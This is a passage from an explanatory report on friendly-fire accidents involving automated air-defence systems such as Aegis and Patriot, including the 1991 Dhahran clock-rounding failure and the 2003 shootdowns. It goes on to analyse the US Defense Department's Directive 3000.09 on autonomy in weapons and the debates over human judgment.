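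Fighting has continued in 2026, now mainly with Iran. On 7 May, missiles, drones and small boats attacked three destroyers passing through the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East, said that US forces stopped the attacks and that nothing hit an American ship or aircraft. On 4 December, an American F-16 went down near the strait. The military first suspected an Iranian missile but said two days later that another US aircraft had targeted the jet by mistake (Lee, 2026). The pilot survived, and the finding is preliminary. The Pentagon also said it would replace the phrase "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". No Navy ship is publicly known to have shot down another American aircraft since the *Gettysburg*, though the F-16 case shows that early explanations can change.

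### Automatic fire and human decisions

In the accidents above, automatic fire caused far fewer deaths than human decisions did.

| Accident | What led to the outcome | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| *Stark*, 1987 | People left the ship's defenses unready | 37 |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | The captain ordered fire after false reports from his crew, which the displays made hard to catch | 290 |
| *El Paso*, 1989 | The gun fired again at a falling drone, with another ship in the line of fire | 1 |
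| *Jarrett*, 1991 | The gun fired automatically, apparently at another ship's chaff | 0 |
| *Yūgiri*, 1996 | An officer gave the order too early, and the gun attacked the towing aircraft | 0 |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | The captain ordered fire while his identification systems were failing | 0 |

Only the *El Paso* and *Jarrett* accidents came mainly from automatic fire, and the *Yūgiri* accident came partly from it. This doesn't show that automatic fire is safer. Navy crews have nearly always made the decision to launch Aegis missiles themselves, so people have had many more opportunities to make a fatal mistake. The Phalanx also has a much shorter range than an Aegis missile, so an airliner is less likely to be within its range.

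On the *Vincennes*, whether Auto-Special would have fired at Flight 655 depends on the rule it was following. The computer had the correct altitude, so Auto-Special would not have fired under a rule that required the aircraft to be descending. Under a rule that treated any approaching aircraft without a friendly military reply as hostile, it could have destroyed the plane just as the crew did, and probably sooner. On the *Gettysburg*, automatic fire would have been less likely to help, because the computer would have used the same faulty identification data as the captain. It might also have fired at the third jet, which the crew targeted but spared.

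## Software failure and friendly fire in the Patriot system

The Army's Patriot missile system, which units first received in January 1984, was meant to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe. It can do much the same work as the Navy's Aegis system, but the Army gave its computers more control and came to treat automatic fire as the normal setting. In 1991, a rounding error kept a Patriot battery from firing at a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly jets, killing three aircrew.

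### Identification and engagement modes

In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery had one radar, a control station and eight launchers. About six batteries made up a battalion, which coordinated them from its own center. A crew decides separately how much identification and how much firing to leave to the computer. The table is based on the description by Kahn and colleagues.

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew does |
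|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays the tracks | Labels each track, using its location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions |
| Automatic identification | Labels the tracks, using the same information | Can question the labels |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Picks out threats and ranks them | Authorizes each launch |
| Automatic engagement | Fires at threats that meet set criteria | Can halt an engagement |

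An operator can also abort a missile in flight, if someone notices the mistake in the seconds before it hits.

In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an older system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and heard about the link from one of the contractor's engineers. Once someone authorized Safeguard to fight, the computer did nearly everything else. That made sense where there was little friendly traffic to hit and a missed warhead could destroy a city, but Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft and confusing radar echoes.

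Patriot also inherited Safeguard's lack of intermediate settings, so operators had few chances to influence an engagement in automatic mode. Hawley calls the logic "brittle", meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. His early studies supported not using automatic mode against ordinary aircraft, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use it.

The Army changed its view of automatic engagement because of ballistic missiles. From 1988 it upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ones such as the Scud, which travels about a mile every second. If the radar detects one 60 miles away, the crew has about a minute to confirm the track, choose a launcher and fire early enough to hit the missile at a safe distance. Hawley agrees that people cannot do this by hand, especially when many missiles arrive together. By 2002, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the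 default.

The argument for speed is sound, but it applies only once the computer has correctly recognized a ballistic missile, and it is not a reason to trust that recognition.

### The rounding error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains why the battery assigned to protect the nearby air base did not fire.

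Patriot follows a fast target by predicting where it will be next. The radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate a small region of sky, called the range gate. If the next echo falls inside the gate, the system confirms the Scud and keeps tracking it. The system discards everything outside the gate, including the Scud's echo if the gate is in the wrong place.

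The system's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on. To predict a position, the software had to convert that count into seconds, which amounts to multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Cutting the number off there makes each tenth of a second too short by about 0.0000000954 second. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, so the error was

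3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 second.

GAO gives the same error, and its other figures grow in proportion to the running time, as they should.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 meters per second, but GAO puts the Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,680 meters per second. At that speed the gate would have shifted by about 575 meters, not 687. The explanation holds either way, because the system lost a target once the gate had shifted by half its length, or 137 meters, and both distances are more than four times that.

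Nobody had noticed the problem earlier, partly because nobody had expected to use Patriot this way. Its designers meant it to stay in one place for a few hours, then move before the Soviets found it. They also meant it to shoot at aircraft flying less than half as fast as a Scud. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in one place and ran for days.

The Army knew about the error two weeks before the attack. On 11 February the office in Alabama that managed Patriot received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials could have calculated from this that the gate would shift by 50 percent, and lose the target, after 20 hours. They did not, because they assumed that American crews were not running their systems for eight hours at a time. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very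 long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because arranging wartime transport had taken the Army that long.

The crew could have prevented the failure without new software by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The message of 21 February could have included an instruction to restart every eight hours.

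The discovery also depended on data from Israel. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them. The American caution is understandable during a war, but it left the Army relying on another country's measurements to learn how its own weapon was performing.

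*Machine Failing* attributes the deaths to the distance between the people who wrote Patriot's software and the soldiers who used it. The chronology supports that view, but the project office also failed to draw an obvious conclusion from data it already had.

The Patriot battery at Dhahran fired no missile at the Scud, which also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The battery did not attack anyone by mistake, so the accident is little evidence of whether automatic fire endangers friendly aircraft. Giving the crew control of the launch would not have helped, since the system could not track the Scud.

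### The three incidents of 2003

The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the 1991 war, but others were less sure that it had worked. Theodore Postol, a scientist and critic of the system, told Congress in 1992 that optical evidence pointed to high miss rates. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft when Patriot was in automatic mode. He wrote a paper that year warning about the mode and urged Army developers to be careful with it, but he did not persuade them. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training.

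When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, according to Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the secretary of defense. Patriot was not assigned to defend against aircraft. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The danger to friendly pilots came from software that mistook their aircraft for missiles or detected missiles that did not exist.

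| Incident | Mistake | Patriot's mode | Human decision | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, 22 March | Computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile | Accounts differ | Crew launched in self-defense, according to the British inquiry | 2 |
| US F-16, 25 March | Pilot took a Patriot battery for an enemy one | Not reported; Patriot did not fire | Pilot fired at the battery | 0 |
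| US F/A-18, 2 April | System reported a ballistic missile that did not exist | Automatic, with launchers on standby | Battalion officer ordered the launchers to ready | 1 |

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, got no answer to their IFF query, and had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, and Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died instantly.

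The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because engineers had based them on the many types in use around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have. A jet descending toward an airfield near the battery met those criteria. According to *Machine Failing*, testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for such missiles, but the Army had not corrected the fault or told crews about it in training.

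Two IFF checks should have protected the Tornado. The encrypted one, Mode 4, failed because the aircraft's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The simpler one, Mode 1, failed because the battery had never loaded the codes. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The British inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from others, not that the computer fired by itself.

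It is not entirely clear whether a person or the computer launched the missile. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was only semi-automatic and a person confirmed the wrong target. The British inquiry says the crew launched the missile, and its account is probably the most reliable because it had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The accounts may also be compatible, since Hawley mentions an automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, which suggests that a crew could leave those to the computer and decide about other threats itself.

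American and British investigators also emphasized different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news story, reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew and blamed the jet's transponder. The British inquiry also blamed the transponder but listed seven other contributing factors, including Patriot's classification criteria, the rules for firing, and the crew's training to react quickly and trust the system. It found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

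In the second incident, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his plane. He believed it was an Iraqi battery about to shoot. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* says he destroyed the battery, while Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* says only that he bombed a radar. Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots were afraid to fly near them, which makes his reaction easier to understand.

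By the time of the third incident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fight ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant that crews should prepare to fire, but the computers were still in automatic mode and already had a target, so the first launcher to become available fired. The launch killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

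There was no ballistic missile. When several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could interfere and produce false tracks. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that turns on its own seeker near the end of its flight and hits the target directly. Hawley believes the seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to White's jet.

The official summary, as reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, is less specific. It says that two batteries misidentified the jet as a missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures. The Army's investigators recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this judgment was made in hindsight, and doubts that the crews knew they had fired at an aircraft.

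The officer's mistake was natural because getting ready and firing are separate steps on most weapons, and the standby rule had been in use for less than two weeks. The rule turned a routine order into permission to fire, and the officer either did not know what mode the batteries were in or forgot. A precaution added during a war needs the same hazard analysis as the original design, even though it is least likely to get it then.

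### Why rare errors mattered

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the campaign and nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged. At that ratio, a small error rate can produce a large share of wrong targets, as it can when LOCAAS searches for one launcher among hundreds of civilian vehicles.

The table assumes that Patriot fires at all nine missiles and at every friendly flight that it mistakes for one.

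| Chance of mistaking a friendly flight for a missile | Expected mistakes in 41,000 flights | Share of all engagements that are against friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. But it fired on only 11 occasions, nine of them at missiles, so 18 percent of its engagements were against its own side. *Machine Failing* reports 25 percent by counting three incidents out of 12, but the third was the F-16's attack on the Patriot.

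These are averages over the whole campaign. Many of the flights never came near a Patriot, so the risk to those that did was higher. The errors were also systematic, since any jet with a broken transponder that descended toward the wrong battery would have been in the same danger as the Tornado. But with some 60 batteries deployed, one flight could pass several of them. The board estimated that Patriots could have had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft.

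An error rate this low is very hard to detect by testing. If one in 20,500 friendly aircraft would draw fire, testers who flew 1,000 past a battery under realistic conditions would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing no mistakes. They need simulators to present anything like wartime numbers of aircraft, but a simulator reproduces only the problems its programmers know about.

The same software could have been acceptable in the war its designers expected. In a battle with 500 incoming missiles and 100 friendly flights, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce one mistake in every hundred such battles. The board said that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for Iraq.

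It did not consider Patriot a failure. It judged the defense against missiles a "substantial success", with eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But it found serious problems in three areas:

- **IFF:** Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had ever found the support for a proper repair.
- **Shared information:** Commanders tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft pooled what they detected. In practice they lacked the communication links and could not reliably match one another's tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".
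- **Procedures, displays and software:** The board wanted operators to have more control over what the system did, which would require changes to all of these and to training.

It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Tornado had followed the published route home, but the route's planners had not accounted for the Patriots' positions.

*Machine Failing* argues that more operator control was unlikely to have helped much, because operators had so little time and such poor information. This is a good reason not to rely on operator control alone. An extra minute would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. Repairing IFF and narrowing the classification criteria to the missiles Iraq possessed would each have reduced false alarms without requiring anyone to wait. Human review is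 most useful for the errors that remain after such fixes.

### Hawley's findings on training and vigilance

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The laboratory's study began with operator vigilance and expanded to cover 20 years of Patriot's development.

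Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared crews to supervise it. Training concentrated on getting soldiers certified to join the crew rotation. They learned fixed procedures, which the Army's board of inquiry criticized as "rote drills", and instructors took successful drills as proof of readiness. In Hawley's view, soldiers trained this way do well in situations they have practiced but badly in those where the computer also fails.

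Hawley argues that automation increases the need for expertise. An operator who launches each missile by hand gets constant practice, but a supervisor may do nothing for weeks and then have to recognize a subtle error within seconds. The supervisor must therefore understand how the software classifies a target and what could fool it. Without that knowledge, the authority to halt an engagement is of little use. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode.

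Poor equipment design added to these problems. Hawley recalled in an interview for *Machine Failing* that one early Patriot control was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. His tests had revealed this, but the Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent so much money on it.

He recommends treating the system as fallible, training crews on difficult cases until they know when to trust it, and testing prototypes with expert users while engineers can still change the design. He is less sure than he once was that this is enough. People are very poor at watching a machine for long periods when nothing happens, and he no longer knows what "adequately trained" would mean for such a job. This doubt is in some tension with his demand for more training, because if even good supervisors lose their concentration, better training will reduce errors but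 not make supervision dependable.

Much of Hawley's evidence is his own experience, and because he warned the Army in 1992, he has an interest in showing that he was right. But his account agrees with the British inquiry, which separately criticized training that taught crews to trust the system, and with the Army board's remark about drills. A senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley himself makes the weaker claim that researchers in his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make, but not when or how often.

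### What changed, and friendly fire since 2003

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations in Iraq, made the quickest change. After White's death, it barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defense, without an Air Force controller's approval. That protected pilots, but there is often no time to get approval before a ballistic missile lands. Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately for the soldiers Patriot was protecting, no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

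The Army added oversight to the decisions leading to a launch. It put situations like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to query the system about why it had classified a track a certain way. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong. Britain decided to modify the Tornado so the cockpit would warn of every kind of IFF failure, and to have every crew check its IFF with a controller after takeoff.

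Other problems lasted much longer. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and that it still moved soldiers out of the control station before they became really proficient. When the Army tested software upgrades, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially if the test departed from its script. The Army did keep testing with soldiers. According to DOT&E, one upgrade's user trial began in May 2012 and ended the following January with a second round of retesting.

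No American Patriot crew is publicly known to have shot down a friendly aircraft since 2003. The Air Force's restrictions deserve some of the credit along with the new training, because they would have prevented many mistakes however skilled the crews were.

Allied crews also operate Patriot, and two later losses have raised suspicions of friendly fire. In August 2024 Ukraine investigated whether a Patriot had shot down one of its own F-16s, according to a headline reproduced in DefenseMirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in "Friendly Fire"* (2026). This remains only a possible case of friendly fire.

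The other loss came on 2 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, when three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. Central Command said Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the jets down by mistake, but did not say whether the fire came from the ground or from another aircraft. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible.

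The evidence points more strongly to a fighter pilot. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably to blame. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on three sources, that a single jet fired three missiles. These sources were anonymous and describing early reports, but their account is specific, while New Lines did not give the basis for the consensus. In December, Abraham's *Iran war* (2026) still attributed the losses only to "Kuwaiti air defences". If a pilot did fire all three missiles, the war's most serious friendly-fire loss of aircraft so far did not involve Patriot's automation.

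## The written rules for autonomy in Directive 3000.09

When the Army made automatic fire the default for Patriot and the Navy left most Aegis launches to people, the Defense Department had no department-wide rule on how much a weapon could do by itself. By 2009, according to Work, the technology had advanced so far that weapon designers asked the Office of the Secretary of Defense what it would allow. The department answered with Directive 3000.09, issued on 21 November 2012. Paul Scharre, whose *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) annotates a later edition, led the group that drafted it.

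The directive aimed to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could cause unintended engagements, in words the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time. Much of the directive turned existing practice into policy. Pentagon leaders had worried that LOCAAS would become more dangerous the longer it searched, and the directive required weapons to finish an engagement within the time their commanders intended. It also let the services keep their supervised defenses, such as Phalanx and Patriot, without special permission. The main new requirement was that anyone who wanted to build a more autonomous weapon had to persuade senior officials before full development began, and again before units received it.

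A directive binds the military but is not a law, so the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Duties that apply to every weapon

The 2023 edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with or without AI. Its best-known requirement is that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has no formal definition of "appropriate". Tan reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on where a weapon operates. A person can reasonably approve each shot from a drone circling a town, but not each burst from a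 gun facing a missile 25 seconds away. The flexibility makes sense, but it also makes it hard to show that a weapon breaks the rule.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A weapon with no data link, like the original LOCAAS, cannot get that input, so it can only break off.

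Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must look for emergent behavior, which is unplanned behavior that arises from the interaction of a system's parts. After the first operational tests, they must check that later software changes have not weakened important safety features. For weapons with AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. That would be an advantage in a war, but corrections must also be delivered quickly, as shown by the Patriot software that reached Dhahran a day late.

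The rules on controls and displays address failures like those aboard the *Gettysburg* and in the Patriot batteries. Trained operators must be able to see what the system will do, what they need to do themselves and what state the system is in. They also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003 would have benefited from a plain warning that this would fire a missile. The rules on training are close to what Hawley wanted from the Army. The services must certify that operators have had training in the weapon's capabilities and tactics, and must periodically review whether that training explains the weapon's limits under enemy action.

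The directive sets no numerical thresholds for these duties. The department asks for "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements, and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The lack of thresholds matters because even a very low error rate made friendly aircraft a large share of Patriot's targets in 2003. The directive also requires system safety work under MIL-STD-882E, and its approvals are in addition to other reviews, including those of the engineering safety boards.

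### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon system needs senior approval unless its intended use fits an exemption. The department exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
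- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemptions for supervised defenses cover only weapons that attack materiel (military equipment). The directive entirely excludes some other systems, including mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. Horowitz told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

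Applying these rules to older weapons shows where the boundaries fall.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, Aegis or Patriot in automatic mode | No, if it is defending a ship or base | Supervised defense against materiel |
| CBU-105 bomb | No | A person selects the group of vehicles |
| CAPTOR mine | No | The directive excludes mines |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | Yes, if officials agree with Work that it is autonomous | It may find and attack a ship nobody selected |
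| LOCAAS without a data link | Yes | It selects a target after launch |
| LOCAAS with an operator choosing every target | No | It is semi-autonomous |

The exempt weapons include Patriot and Phalanx, which have both killed people on their own side. Limiting a weapon to materiel targets did not protect everyone in those cases and would not now, because a crewed fighter jet still counts as materiel. The exemption has a good rationale, since a ship's crew may die if the gun does not fire at once. But it is based on urgency and familiarity with the weapons, and their accident record gives little reason to think they need less scrutiny.

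An exemption also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. A commander who wanted to turn a ship's defensive gun into a weapon that searched for and attacked boats on its own would need separate approval. Department guidance must require programs to document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, before development and again before fielding.

### A loitering weapon under review

A hypothetical loitering munition searches an area of 100 square miles for up to 30 minutes. Its software has learned from images to recognize mobile missile launchers. In one mode, an operator confirms each target over a data link. In the other, the weapon attacks by itself if jamming cuts the link.

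1. **Classification.** The confirmation mode alone would be semi-autonomous and exempt. The jamming mode makes the munition an autonomous weapon system, and because it hunts for launchers instead of defending anything, it needs senior review. If the program is unsure, its service can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose members come from the department's policy, legal, testing, acquisition and AI offices and the Joint Staff.
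2. **Approval before development.** The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps to the 100 square miles and 30 minutes, limits the effects of failures and tampering, and accounts for the risk to buses and other non-targets. They also need realistic test plans, a plan for following the department's AI ethics principles and a preliminary legal review.
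3. **Testing.** Testers jam the link, set out decoys and drive civilian trucks through the box. Suppose the software mistakes a fuel tanker for a launcher. The engineers retrain it, and the testers repeat the relevant tests.
4. **Approval before fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research under secretary. The officials now want demonstrated results: crews who understand the controls, tests under realistic conditions, proof that engineers can correct bad behavior quickly, and a finished legal review. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could make it fail.
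5. **Later changes.** The officials approved the munition for open desert. If the Army wants to use it in towns, or to add radar trucks to its target library, it may have to repeat both reviews. It must do so if the change is substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval.

Any of the three officials can stop the weapon at either stage, which gives this review more power than the Navy's safety board, whose objections acquisition officials can overrule. But before development, the reviewers judge a design and plans. They can ask how the software will tell a tanker from a launcher, but may have little evidence of whether it can. They have more evidence at the later stage, but by then the department has spent much of the money and may have units waiting for the weapon.

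In "cases of urgent military need", the under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not cover the separate duties to test the weapon, train its operators and review its legality. But the directive does not define an urgent need, set an expiry date for waivers or require anyone to tell the public about them.

### What changed in 2023

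The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense. Horowitz, whose office oversaw the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change."

 Breaking Defense also quoted him as saying that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. Several clauses that affect safety did change, though.

| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other conditions |
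| Semi-autonomous weapons | Design must keep the weapon from attacking targets no authorized person has selected | No separate design rule, but the definition covers only weapons intended to attack selected targets |
| Defense of uncrewed vehicles | No exemption from senior review | Exempt if an operator supervises |
| AI | No special principles | Five ethics principles and added testing duties |
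| Help for programs | No standing working group | Working group and flowchart |

Adding area to the limits was an improvement because a weapon can stay within its time limit and still attack something miles from where its commander expected. Dropping the design rule that Work quotes from the 2012 text could matter when a drone loses contact with its operator. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify than the older ones, because automatic fire from an empty boat protects only the boat, rather than a crew, and may endanger people nearby.

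Other changes were administrative. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 edition assigned duties to an under secretary whose post the department later split in two. Human Rights Watch called the new edition an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

The White House memorandum of 5 June set a deadline of about 3 September for updating the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. As of December 2026, the latest public text appears to be the 2023 edition, and it is unclear from the public record whether the department met the deadline. The memorandum could lead to looser or stricter rules in a new edition. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid deployment of AI, but it also calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system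 and take corrective action. If that requirement were applied strictly to each munition, it would rule out some weapons that nobody can contact after launch.

### The missing public record of reviews

Human Rights Watch reports that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had been through the senior review. When campaigners asked about reviews in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons.

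The lack of known reviews may be partly because the exemptions cover most of what the military already used. People may also have misunderstood the rules. Horowitz writes in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups seemed to think the department was stockpiling them. Officials who thought the weapons were banned had little reason to propose one for review.

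Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review process is. No public case shows the reviewers rejecting a weapon, demanding a safer design or approving something that later failed. Earlier leaders' decision not to field LOCAAS came before the directive, so it is not evidence of how well the written procedure works.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive does not require a human in the loop, approving each attack, or even on the loop, able to stop it, though many people believe it does. It determines which weapons need extra review, and Lawfare, a legal affairs site, describes a similar misperception that it bans some of them. Defensive weapons need a supervising operator to qualify for the exemptions from this review, but a program can seek senior approval to do without one.

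The AI principles come closest to requiring a way to stop a weapon, because they include the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behavior. But they do not require a person to watch every engagement, and a weapon that shuts itself down might satisfy them.

Work defends this flexibility by citing the CBU-105. Its 40 skeets attack within seconds of release, so putting a human in the loop would take 40 operators, each deciding almost instantly. He fears that if every weapon required a human in the loop, commanders would use unguided weapons instead, which could kill more civilians. His example is persuasive for a weapon that searches for seconds, but much less so for one that searches for half an hour, because an operator might then have time to notice a bus.

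He also thought the directive did too little to explain how a person's decision to use a weapon relates to what the weapon does afterward. In 2021 he proposed seven principles to fill the gap:

1. A responsible human chain of command must guide every use of the weapon and set its objectives and limits.
2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone, including by activating an autonomous weapon.
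3. People remain responsible for the use of force and for legal judgments, and cannot transfer that responsibility to machines.
4. Anyone who authorizes or operates the weapon must know enough about its performance, its target and its surroundings, including whether civilians are present, to judge whether the attack is lawful.
5. Once a person starts the sequence, the weapon may finish it without further oversight, within authorized limits such as time and area.
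6. An attack meets the standard of appropriate human judgment if it follows directly from a person's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack. Supervision during the attack is optional and depends on the circumstances.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is not behaving as expected, and must investigate unintended attacks on noncombatants.

The main objection is that the judgment a person makes when activating a weapon may be too remote from the eventual attack. Tan imagines a brigade sending a drone swarm against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander who approved an attack on the formation would be responsible for an unlawful strike on something else.

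At 15 miles per hour, the tanks could have traveled five miles in 20 minutes, so the drones might have to search a circle of about 79 square miles. The commander knew where one group of vehicles was, but may know nothing about the farms and roads in the rest of the circle.

Work's requirement that operators know about the surroundings partly answers this objection, since a commander who knows nothing about most of the search area cannot properly judge the attack. But his principles don't specify how old the information may be or how much the scene may change before someone must decide again. The right limits will differ between an empty desert and a suburb, but a program could still set them for each approved use. The directive's rule on breaking off an engagement would then apply at a definite point.

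Critics of the American standard often prefer "meaningful human control". An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that "meaningful" is also too vague and proposes "mindful" instead, to emphasize deliberate, conscious judgment. A mindful-control standard would rule out an operator who approves targets without thinking, but it would not settle Tan's case, because the commander may have thought carefully about the formation before it scattered.

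### The 2026 dispute over definitions

The order to update the directive made an old argument about terminology more urgent. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system is broad enough to include ordinary weapons that are decades old. A ban on everything it covers would therefore take away ships' defensive guns. Speaking to Schneider, Horowitz criticized the AI company Anthropic for using the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" in its dispute with the Pentagon because, he said, nobody knows what it means. He did not object to the company's position that large language models are not ready for such weapons.

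Tan wants the department to explain how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined, since many groups fall between one formation of tanks and "any armored vehicle". The definition matters because a weapon that attacks a specific group can skip the senior review usually required for one that attacks a general class of target.

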